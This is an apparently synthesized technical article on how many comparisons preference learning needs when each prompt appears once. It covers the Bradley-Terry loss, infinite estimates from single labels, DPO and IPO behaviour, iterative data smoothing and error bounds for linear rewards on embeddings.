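# Sample complexity of preference learning when each prompt is compared only once

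## Preference data in which prompts do not repeat

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that fits a model to judgments that one option is better than another. Developers of large language models rely on it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is helpful or a story engaging. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Another AI model can replace the human judges.

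The sample complexity of a preference-learning procedure is the number of comparisons it needs to bring a stated error below a stated level. The classical theory of paired comparison developed around tournaments, where the same players meet many times and luck in one match averages out over the others. In most preference data for language models, almost every prompt (the input to which a response is given) appears only once, with one pair of responses and one label. Such single-comparison data provide no repeated judgments to average within a prompt, so a reward model's accuracy on one prompt depends mostly on judgments about other prompts.

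### Collecting a comparison

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, was collected. A crowdworker writes a chat message asking for help with some task. The interface shows two responses, from one model or from two, and the worker picks the more helpful and honest one. The worker then continues the conversation with a follow-up message, and two new responses appear. For a separate harmlessness dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, but the team discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as plain wins and losses.

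A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. The prompt for each is all the text the model receives before it answers, which grows with each turn, so each prompt is different and is compared only once. But the four prompts overlap heavily, so the data contain fewer separate situations than comparisons.

A single label is weak evidence. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while coin flips would agree 50% of the time. They still put variety ahead of checking labels, hoping that varied data would be as useful for the effort as a smaller, more carefully validated set.

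Meta made the same choice on a larger scale, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons (*Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. The team used two-way comparisons mainly to collect the widest range of prompts.

### How many comparisons each prompt gets

More recent human preference datasets often keep one pair per prompt but use more annotators for each label. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, each with a prompt and responses from two different models. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 to 3. The team kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the sample if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. This makes each label less noisy than a single crowdworker's, but it also removes some of the prompts on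 which people disagree most.

Other datasets do repeat prompts. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 instructions and had GPT-4 score them, which gives about 5.3 pairs per prompt. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) pairs a preferred answer, usually written by an expert, with rejected answers from several models. *ResponseRank* (2025) runs its experiments on MultiPref, which has about two pairs per prompt and four human judgments on each pair, but keeps only one judgment in four at random to imitate typical RLHF data.

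| Dataset | Described by | Pairs | Pairs per prompt | Judgment behind each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Bai and colleagues | about 160,000 | 1 per conversational turn | one crowdworker |
| Meta's preference data | *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | 1 | one annotator |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | 1 | 3–5 annotators, merged |
| MultiPref | *ResponseRank* | 10,461 | 2.0 | four annotators |
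| Expert-written dataset | *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | 5,386 | 2.4 | expert annotators |
| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | 340,025 | 5.3 | GPT-4 scores |

It is hard to say how far this list represents current commercial practice. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference data released for models. He knows of no open model whose makers have published all their human preference data and how they collected it, and the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. Developers do use the open datasets. For example, the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, including 36,000 from HelpSteer3.

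### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Write x for a prompt and y1, y2 for two responses to it. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that

P(y1 beats y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The curve σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and this rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and more than 99% for a difference of 5.

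Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each response has a fixed true reward, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the older Thurstone model, whose curve has a slightly different shape. The formula is therefore a fairly strong assumption about how people disagree, because it applies the same spread of biases to every prompt, so a contentious question and a dull one can differ only in the gap between the rewards.

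To fit the model, a developer looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. With n comparisons, and with y⁺ for the response that won and y⁻ for the one that lost, this maximum likelihood estimate minimizes

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

This is the cross-entropy loss. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. If many people judged the same pair and a fraction p of them chose y1, the loss on that pair would be lowest where σ of the gap equals p, which is a gap of log(p/(1 − p)). With a single label, p can only be 0 or 1, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

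### Only differences within a prompt count

Take any function c that depends on the prompt alone and add it to the reward, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

A shift in scores that depends only on the prompt cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so it changes neither the label probabilities nor the loss on a dataset of any size. Descriptions of the Bradley-Terry model usually mention that adding one constant to all the scores makes no difference, but here each prompt can have its own constant. For example, a reward model that scores two responses 3 and 1 gives the same label probabilities as one that scores them −40 and −42.

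A trained network still outputs a number for every prompt. The part of that number that depends only on the prompt comes from the network's initial weights and architecture, and the labels do not correct it. Because their reward model's raw scores have no direct meaning, Bai and colleagues tested it for gender bias by looking at differences between the scores of matched sentences.

The shift does not affect the choice among responses to one prompt, because every candidate gains the same amount. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another, so the labels do not support a fixed cut-off such as "accept anything above 2". Comparisons between responses to different prompts would provide this information. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting them, though mainly on the ground that the rewards in such pairs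 tend to differ more and so are easier to tell apart.

### Ranking chatbots and training a reward model

The same formula also produces public chatbot leaderboards, where the scores are much easier to estimate. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, people vote between the replies of two models. Each model is a "player" and gets one score. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model. Estimating N scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the best known methods take on the order of N log³ N. For 130 models, ignoring constant factors, those come to about 630 and 15,000 comparisons, both far fewer than the leaderboard has.

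In reward modelling, each player is a prompt paired with a response. Each player appears in only one comparison, so there are N/2 comparisons for N players. With 100,000 prompts, there are 200,000 players and 100,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 2.4 million.

More prompts would not close that gap, because each new comparison adds two new responses, so the unknown scores always outnumber the comparisons. The comparisons also never link one prompt's responses to another's, whereas in a sports league, A and C are linked if A beat B and B beat C. Estimating a separate score for each response would therefore fail at every sample size.

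LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations gathered between April and July of that year. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, the catalogue entry for the data, warns that prompts are "almost never reused across pairs". The models do recur from vote to vote, which is all that a leaderboard requires, so the same votes can be plentiful for ranking models but too sparse for estimating preferences on any one prompt.

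A reward model can score a new response using features that the response shares with others, much as sports analysts predict a new team's strength from its players or budget. For text, the features are an embedding, the vector by which a language model represents a prompt and response. In the common design that Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the vector at the last token of the response into one number. The reward for response y to prompt x is r(x, y) = f(Ψ(x, y)), where Ψ is the embedding and f is a single function for all prompts. The unknowns are now the parameters of f, and every comparison carries information about them. The model can also score responses that nobody has compared, but the quality of those scores depends on whether responses that people value similarly have similar embeddings.

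### Three errors that "sample complexity" can refer to

The reward model is used to improve a policy, a rule that gives a distribution over responses to each prompt. A language model is a policy. The reference policy is the model before preference training, and the compared responses usually come from it or from closely related models. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, commonly with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. A claim about how many comparisons are enough can concern the error at any of three points in this process.

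The least demanding target is the preference probability, which is judged by how well the fitted model predicts labels on new comparisons. The usual measure is held-out accuracy. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* matched 63.2% of held-out labels on Meta's own helpfulness data, with 80.7% where the annotator had called one response significantly better and 54.7% where the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure. The last figure is low partly because people's judgments on such pairs are close to a coin flip, which no model can reliably predict. Calibration is a finer test. When a model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer it about 70% of the time. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness data alone were well calibrated. Guarantees for this target require new comparisons to resemble the old ones, and preferences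 to vary with the embedding in a regular enough way to learn. They do not strictly require a reward to exist, because any classifier can predict labels.

Recovering the reward difference r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) requires further assumptions. The Bradley-Terry formula has to be correct, because it converts the preference probability p into a reward difference. The rewards also have to be bounded, because the conversion multiplies small errors in p by roughly 1/(p(1 − p)), which is large when p is near 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.999 and the estimate is 0.99, the probability is off by only 0.009, but the reward difference is off by about 2.3. The same error near 0.5 changes the reward difference by only about 0.04. Sun and colleagues find this factor in their own bound and conclude that the compared responses should be fairly close in reward.

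Suboptimality is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best policy or another named policy. If J(π) is the expected true reward when prompts arrive as usual and π answers them, the suboptimality of the trained policy π̂ against a comparator π* is J(π*) − J(π̂). A shift c(x) adds the same amount to both terms, so it drops out here too. But accurate reward differences on the compared responses are no longer enough. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data only compare A with B. The reward model may get that difference exactly right and still score C far too high by extrapolation, and a policy trained to maximize the score will then choose C. A guarantee therefore also requires coverage, the assumption that the compared responses provide enough information about the responses the relevant policies would give. This problem also arises in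 practice. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the policy's responses change, and Meta's team gathered fresh comparisons from the latest model before each new round of training.

Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of several sampled responses requires only ranking them correctly, not knowing the exact reward differences, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work equally well. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences, because it weighs each gain in reward against how far the policy has to move to get it.

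## What one comparison reveals about its own prompt

Suppose that every response to every prompt has its own score, which no other score constrains. Nobody builds a reward model this way, but a large network trained for long enough on the same comparisons can come close, because it has enough parameters to fit each label separately. This case also shows what a comparison contributes on its own, without information from other prompts.

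### A graph of isolated edges

Preference data can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each prompt-response pair and a line for each comparison. A chatbot leaderboard gives a densely connected graph, while single-comparison data give separate segments, with no path from one prompt to another. Connecting all N points takes at least N − 1 lines, about twice as many as single-comparison data contain. With random pairing, it takes about (N/2) log N lines before every point is likely to have one, which is one way to explain the N log N requirement that Sun and colleagues cite.

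The missing links between prompts do little harm by themselves, because they leave only each prompt's constant c(x) undetermined. The trouble is that each segment carries only one label. Write dᵢ for the winner's score minus the loser's score in comparison i. With free scores, each dᵢ can change without changing any other, so the loss

L = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−dᵢ))

splits into n separate problems. Each term keeps falling as dᵢ grows and never reaches a minimum. The maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference is therefore infinite in the winner's favour for every pair in the dataset, whether the annotator was certain or guessing.

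If the true difference is 1, the estimate is infinite in the wrong direction 27% of the time.

Ranking more responses to the same prompt does not make the estimate finite. A finite estimate exists only if, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. One annotator's ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but the top response loses none of them, so its score still has no finite optimum. Only conflicting labels can keep the estimate finite, and three independent labels on a pair whose true scores differ by 1 all agree 41% of the time.

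### One pair compared 1,000 times, another once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how an estimate from a single comparison can spoil an otherwise well-measured problem. Its example is a bandit, a problem with a single prompt and a fixed set of options called arms. The true reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arms 2 and 3. The data compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and arm 1 with arm 3 once.

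Arm 1 should win about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and the count will rarely be off by more than 30, so the estimated difference between arms 1 and 2 will usually be within about 0.15 of the truth. The difference between arms 1 and 3 is estimated from only one label, so the estimate is +∞ with probability 0.73 and −∞ with probability 0.27. If it is −∞, arm 3 has the highest estimated reward, and a policy that maximizes the estimate picks it and loses the full reward of 1. The thousand comparisons cannot prevent this, because none of them involves arm 3.

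Their theorem generalizes the example to a lower bound. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the cross-entropy loss of the maximum likelihood estimate on new data exceeds the loss of the true reward by more than any constant C. In the construction, each comparison involves arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n and arms 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance that arms 1 and 3 are compared exactly once is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36. The chance that arm 3 then wins is more than 0.26, so the chance of both is about 0.09. A corollary shows that the resulting policy has a suboptimality of at least 1 with the same probability.

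The figure of 0.09 understates the probability of a large loss. If arm 1 wins the single comparison, the estimate has the right sign but is still infinite, so a later win for arm 3 would also make the loss infinite. With more arms, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss approaches 1.

The theorem is consistent with the textbook result that maximum likelihood converges to the truth. The textbook result assumes that each pair comes up at a fixed rate as n grows, so every pair eventually has many labels. In the theorem, the rare pair becomes rarer as n grows, so more data never settle it. Single-comparison data are closer to the theorem, because each new label usually comes with a new prompt. With free scores, every pair in such a dataset has the same problem as arms 1 and 3.

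### Why a second pass through the data can hurt

Developers noticed early that reward models overfit after very few epochs, or passes through the training data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT for only one epoch because more epochs quickly worsened the validation loss. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. When the team shuffled the resulting comparisons into one dataset, the model overfit within a single pass, because each response could appear in several separate updates. Processing all of a prompt's comparisons together stopped the overfitting and improved both validation accuracy and validation loss.

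A small calculation with free scores reproduces the pattern. Suppose every pair has a true difference of 1, and training gradually widens the gap in favour of whichever response won. A fresh label on the same pair agrees with the training label only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), which gives these average losses:

| Gap in favour of the observed winner | Loss on training labels | Loss on fresh labels |
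|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.97 |

The best gap is only 0.43. At a gap of 1, the true size of the difference, the predictions are already worse than coin flips because more than a quarter of the gaps have the wrong sign. The training loss still improves as the gap grows.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse stopping training after one gradient step from equal scores. Each arm's score is then proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-armed example, if arm 3 wins its only comparison, its net score is 1, while arm 1's is about 461, so arm 1 still ranks first. Stopping early thus keeps arms with few comparisons from scoring high, but this only helps when other arms have many. In single-comparison data with free scores, every winner has a net score of 1 and every loser has −1, so one step gives all pairs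 the same gap and leaves 27% of them reversed.

They call cross-entropy's behaviour on rarely compared items the root cause of overfitting in reward models, though they acknowledge that bias in human labels may also contribute. The diagnosis fits the evidence from InstructGPT, but a real network shares parameters across prompts, so the theorem does not predict when the network's loss will start to rise.

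### The same failure in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Write π for the policy, πref for the reference policy, and

h = log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − log(πref(y⁺)/πref(y⁻))

for how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the winner, with the prompt x left out for brevity. DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(τh), where τ is the weight on the KL penalty. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with τh in place of the reward difference. Its derivation shows that, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and preference probabilities are known, the result is the same policy that RLHF would reach with a KL penalty of weight τ.

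With one label per pair, the empirical preference is 0 or 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that even if people prefer y1 only 80% of the time, a few labels can easily all favour it. The loss then keeps falling as h grows, and at the optimum the losing response has probability zero. This is true for every positive τ, because multiplying an infinite h by a positive constant leaves it infinite. The KL penalty therefore doesn't affect where the optimum lies. It does affect a run that stops early, since with a larger τ a smaller shift in the policy produces the same loss.

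One experiment used three possible responses, a, b and c, with one label for each pair. The labels preferred a to b, b to c, and a to c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave essentially all the probability to a at every value of τ tested.

Larger models show related behaviour. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, and sometimes even the preferred response's probability goes to zero. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it can fall while both lose probability to other text, as long as the rejected response loses it faster.

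In theory, RLHF with a separate reward model has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because developers stop training the reward model or regularize it before its scores become extreme. An underfitted reward model gives the policy finite rewards, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

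### A finite target margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from the same paper, replaces the quantity that runs to infinity. The RLHF and DPO objectives reward a policy for the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit as p approaches 1. IPO uses the probability p itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a dataset of comparisons, this leads to the loss

(h − 1/(2τ))².

A winner's log-odds should therefore rise by 1/(2τ) relative to the reference policy, and overshooting this target increases the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, the optimal policy chooses the winner with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99% for τ = 0.1, 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10. So τ controls the distance from the reference even when every label agrees. In the three-response experiment, IPO kept the policy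 from collapsing onto response a when τ was large.

The squared loss also gives a sensible target when labels are repeated. If a fraction p of the labels on a pair favour y1, the best shift towards y1 is (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is finite for any p and zero for a tie. With a single label, the target is always the full margin in one direction or the other, so a clear preference and a near coin flip get the same margin, and the direction is as unreliable as the label.

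The fixed margin also means that a policy can fit the label perfectly and still rank the losing response first, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. This happens when the reference policy favours the loser by more than the margin. With τ = 1, the margin is 0.5. If the reference policy makes the loser twice as likely as the winner, it favours the loser by log 2, or about 0.69, so after a perfect fit the loser is still about 1.2 times as likely as the winner.

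The loss also does not control the whole policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits the ratio between two responses without keeping each response's probability near its reference value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which the data compare only y1 and y2, so infinitely many policies minimize the loss, each giving a different probability to a third response y3. Their uniqueness proof assumes that the compared responses cover every response the reference policy can produce, which one pair per prompt never does. They tested only small bandit problems and left tests on language models to later work.

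### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues keep the reward model and the cross-entropy loss but let the labels soften during training. Their algorithm begins with the observed labels, written as 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. In each epoch:

1. The reward model takes a gradient step of size α on the cross-entropy loss, using the current labels.
2. Each label moves towards the model's own prediction: new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability that the first response wins.

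With β = 0.7, suppose a label is 1 and the model, after its first update, gives the preferred response a 60% chance of winning. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the gap that fits it best is 0.94 instead of infinity. If the model had learned from other comparisons to give the response only a 30% chance, the new label would be 0.51, which indicates almost no preference.

The theory depends on the relative speed of two updates. In a bandit, the estimated difference for a pair moves at a rate proportional to α times the pair's share of the data, while its label moves at rate β. For a pair with many comparisons, the difference settles near its true value before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the label drifts to 1/2 first, and the difference stays near its starting value of zero. In the three-armed example, the estimated difference between arms 1 and 2 moves about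 a thousand times faster than the one between arms 1 and 3, so a wide range of β values falls between the two rates.

Training still has to stop before the algorithm converges; otherwise, every label becomes 1/2 and all rewards become equal. Zhu and colleagues tried a variant with a fixed point at the true rewards, but it did worse and overfit in preliminary experiments.

Their main bandit experiment used 60 comparisons spread over 10 or 20 arms. Maximum likelihood overfit both with and without pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each arm's score. With iterative data smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it converged, and the resulting policy reached the highest reward. They ran this setting with only one random seed.

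The language-model experiments used response pairs from HH-RLHF but replaced the human labels with ones drawn from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores were treated as the true, or "gold", reward. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were then trained on these labels. Their test loss began to rise after one or two epochs under maximum likelihood but kept falling under iterative data smoothing. A 125-million-parameter policy was also trained against the best checkpoint from each method. The gold reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with maximum likelihood but kept growing with iterative data smoothing. On a second dataset, of summaries, maximum likelihood lost little test accuracy with further training, yet the policies still differed clearly in gold reward.

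This is good evidence that softened labels can help a small model, with two reservations. First, the gold reward model generated labels by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment leaves out the ways in which human judgments depart from it. Second, the language-model runs used β = 0.7, against 0.001 in the bandit. At 0.7 an original label keeps less than 3% of its weight after three updates, so the slow-label half of the theory hardly applies. The method then looks more like knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from another model's predicted probabilities, except that here the model learns from its own earlier predictions. Distillation may also be the better explanation for single-comparison data, because no pair in such data is frequent. If each response had its own free score, the algorithm would shrink every gap towards zero, so any benefit has to come from predictions that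 draw on similar prompts.

### What each remedy assumes

Simpler methods also keep the gap finite. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with fixed values such as 0.9 and 0.1 before training. Bounding the rewards forces every score into a range from −B to B. Applied to an isolated pair with one label, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Gap in favour of the observed winner | Main assumption |
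|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Whatever training has reached | The model learns shared patterns before it memorizes single labels |
| Bounded rewards | 2B | True rewards lie within the range |
| Label smoothing | log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1 | Every label has the same chance ε of being wrong |
| IPO | 1/(2τ), in the policy's log-odds | One margin suits every pair, and the reference policy is a sound default |
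| Iterative data smoothing | Shrinks towards 0 over time | The model's predictions are a better guide than a label with little support |

None of these methods changes the direction of an isolated pair's estimate. They limit the damage from a wrong label, but if the true difference is 1, the label is still wrong 27% of the time. Only evidence from other prompts can correct the error, through features that the responses share.

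A finite reward can also be wrong enough to lead to a bad policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example with two candidate reward functions, where the wrong one happens to fit the data better. DPO then puts much more probability on the bad response than a method with a stronger penalty does, even with the same mistaken reward.

Label smoothing can help even though annotators err more on close pairs and it assumes a constant error rate. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes a music reward model trained first on machine-made labels and then on human ones. Without smoothing, the model was so overconfident after the first stage that its loss on human labels could exceed 1.2, compared with 0.69 for giving both options equal probability. Smoothing the machine-made labels raised final accuracy on musicality from 75.2% to 77.8% and made the result less sensitive to when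 training stopped. *GRAM* (2025) derives its own form of label smoothing for reward models that generate their judgments as text, and shows that it amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with extra regularization. This form was more accurate than ordinary smoothing, by about one percentage point or less.

### Which remedies developers use now

Reward models that output a single score are still usually trained for one epoch. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists one epoch for all its models, up to 32 billion parameters. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) also uses one epoch, with a small weight decay, which discourages large parameters, and a small reward-centering term. In its usual form, reward centering penalizes the sum of a pair's two scores, which fixes the arbitrary constant for each prompt but doesn't limit the gap between them.

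The one-epoch rule has exceptions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls one epoch common practice but cites several papers with strong results from two or more, and it trained its own 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry models on HelpSteer3-Preference for one epoch, reporting that they overfit beyond that, but trains reward models that generate text for three. The right number of epochs probably depends on the learning rate, the model and how much the comparisons overlap.

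*CMI-RewardBench* uses label smoothing and stops training after 1.5 epochs. IPO is now used mainly in research on training policies. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) develops an online version, in which the current policy generates new response pairs and a trained preference model labels them. Developers can get as many labels as they want this way, but any errors the preference model learned from single human labels carry over. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its methods on IPO because its preferences are bounded, whereas DPO's implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies IPO partly because its optimal policy has an explicit formula. None of these recent papers trains its reward models with iterative data smoothing.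 The diagnosis seems to have had more lasting influence than the algorithm, perhaps because stopping after one pass adds no work and needs no second step size.

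## Pooling single comparisons with a linear reward on embeddings

A wrong label does less harm when comparisons on other prompts measure the same quantity. The simplest reward model that allows this is linear:

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d fixed numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights to estimate from the comparisons. The features can be hand-made, such as the length of the response, or they can be the coordinates of an embedding from a language model whose parameters stay fixed, with θ as the linear layer on top.

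### Logistic regression on feature differences

For a comparison between y1 and y2 on prompt x, let z = φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2). The reward difference is then θ·z, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(y1 beats y2 | x) = σ(θ·z).

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers, with feature differences as the inputs. The prompt enters only through z, so two comparisons on unrelated prompts with the same z are repeated measurements of θ·z, and no prompt has to appear twice. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the two responses don't even need to answer the same prompt.

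Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in z, so the prompt can affect reward differences only through features that depend on both the prompt and the response.

### A length preference that depends on the prompt

Suppose people generally like longer answers but dislike them when they have asked for brevity. Let ℓ be the length of a response, let c be 1 if the user asked for brevity and 0 otherwise, and use two features, ℓ and c·ℓ. The weight θ₁ is the value of one extra unit of length on an ordinary prompt, and θ₁ + θ₂ is its value on a brevity prompt. Let the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of length, and let the true weights be θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −2. The longer response then wins 73% of comparisons on ordinary prompts and 27% on brevity prompts.

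With n = 10,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt, and a share q = 0.01 of prompts asking for brevity, there are about 100 comparisons on brevity prompts. The longer response should win about 27 of them, which gives an estimated length effect of log(27/73), or about −1. Each of these labels has a 27% chance of wrongly favoring the longer response, but the chance that the longer response wins at least half of the 100 comparisons is less than one in a million.

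The precision of the estimates depends on the covariance matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ over all comparisons, which measures how much the feature differences vary, separately and together. In the example, z is either (1, c) or (−1, −c), so Σ has rows (1, q) and (q, q). Its inverse has rows (q, −q) and (−q, 1), both divided by q(1 − q). The variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair with feature difference z is proportional to zᵀΣ⁻¹z/n. This expression equals 1/(qn) for a pair on a brevity prompt, where z = (1, 1), and 1/((1 − q)n) for a pair on an ordinary prompt, where z = (1, 0).

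Dividing n = 10,000 by zᵀΣ⁻¹z therefore gives the number of comparisons that bear on a given difference, which is 100 for brevity prompts and 9,900 for ordinary ones. After allowing for label noise, the standard error of the length effect is about 0.23 for brevity prompts and 0.023 for ordinary ones.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a developer who can choose what to label next should choose pairs with a large zᵀΣ⁻¹z. In the example, that means labeling more brevity prompts. Raising their share to 10% would cut the standard error of the brevity effect to 0.07, while the other standard error would rise only from 0.023 to 0.024.

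### The error bound

For features in general, Zhu and colleagues assume that φ(x, y) has length at most L and that the true weights θ* have length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. They restrict the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ to weights of length at most B. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

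The norm on the left is given by ‖v‖² = vᵀ(Σ + λI)v, and C is a numerical constant. If the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, λ can be zero. For a fixed reward range, the error is then of order √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. Zhu and colleagues add that a known type of lower-bound argument shows this rate is optimal.

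With λ = 0, ‖v‖² is the average of (v·z)² over the dataset, so the lemma bounds the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on the compared pairs. In the brevity example,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² = (1 − q)(error in the ordinary effect)² + q(error in the brevity effect)².

With q = 0.01, an error of 1 in the brevity effect counts only as much as an error of 0.1 in the ordinary effect. A guarantee for one particular pair requires multiplying the bound by √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), which is 10 for a brevity pair and almost exactly 1 for an ordinary one. The same paper also uses an example about coverage to show that a small average error does not guarantee a good policy.

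The proof sets the curvature of the loss against the noise in the labels. With λ = 0, it goes as follows:

1. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the average of σ′(θ·z)zzᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Because the rewards are bounded, σ′ is never smaller than γ. Moving from θ* to θ* + v therefore adds at least (γ/2)‖v‖² to the loss, on top of the linear change given by the gradient.
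2. The estimate θ̂ fits the labels at least as well as θ* does. For v = θ̂ − θ*, the linear change must therefore be negative and large enough to offset the curvature term. It can be no larger than G‖v‖, where G is the size of the gradient at θ*, measured with Σ⁻¹. Hence ‖v‖ ≤ 2G/γ.
3. At the true weights, the gradient consists only of label noise. It is the average of z times the gap between the true probability and the label. Each gap has mean zero and size at most 1, so G² is on average at most d/n, and with probability 1 − δ it is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

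No step requires a prompt to appear more than once, but the last step requires independent labels. If an annotator with an unusual preference for long answers labeled hundreds of pairs, those labels would not be independent, and the effective number of comparisons would be smaller than n.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) refines the result for a fixed, possibly uneven set of comparisons. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which is like Σ except that each pair counts in proportion to σ′ at its true reward difference. This matrix sets a lower limit on the error of any method, and with enough data, maximum likelihood comes close to that limit. The total error across all weights depends on the sum of the matrix's inverse eigenvalues, whereas some earlier bounds used only the smallest eigenvalue. The difference matters when a few features are rare,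 because a rare feature mostly worsens the estimate of its own weight. If 999 uncorrelated features have variance 1 and one has variance 0.01, the sum is 999 + 100 = 1,099, but a bound that treats every feature like the rarest gives 1,000/0.01 = 100,000.

### Why large reward gaps make labels uninformative

The constant γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of LB. For LB = 1, 1/γ is about 5.1, and for LB = 5 it is about 150. But two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, and the proof in the paper's appendix uses that larger difference. If γ is the slope at 2LB, 1/γ is about 9.5 for LB = 1 and about 22,000 for LB = 5.

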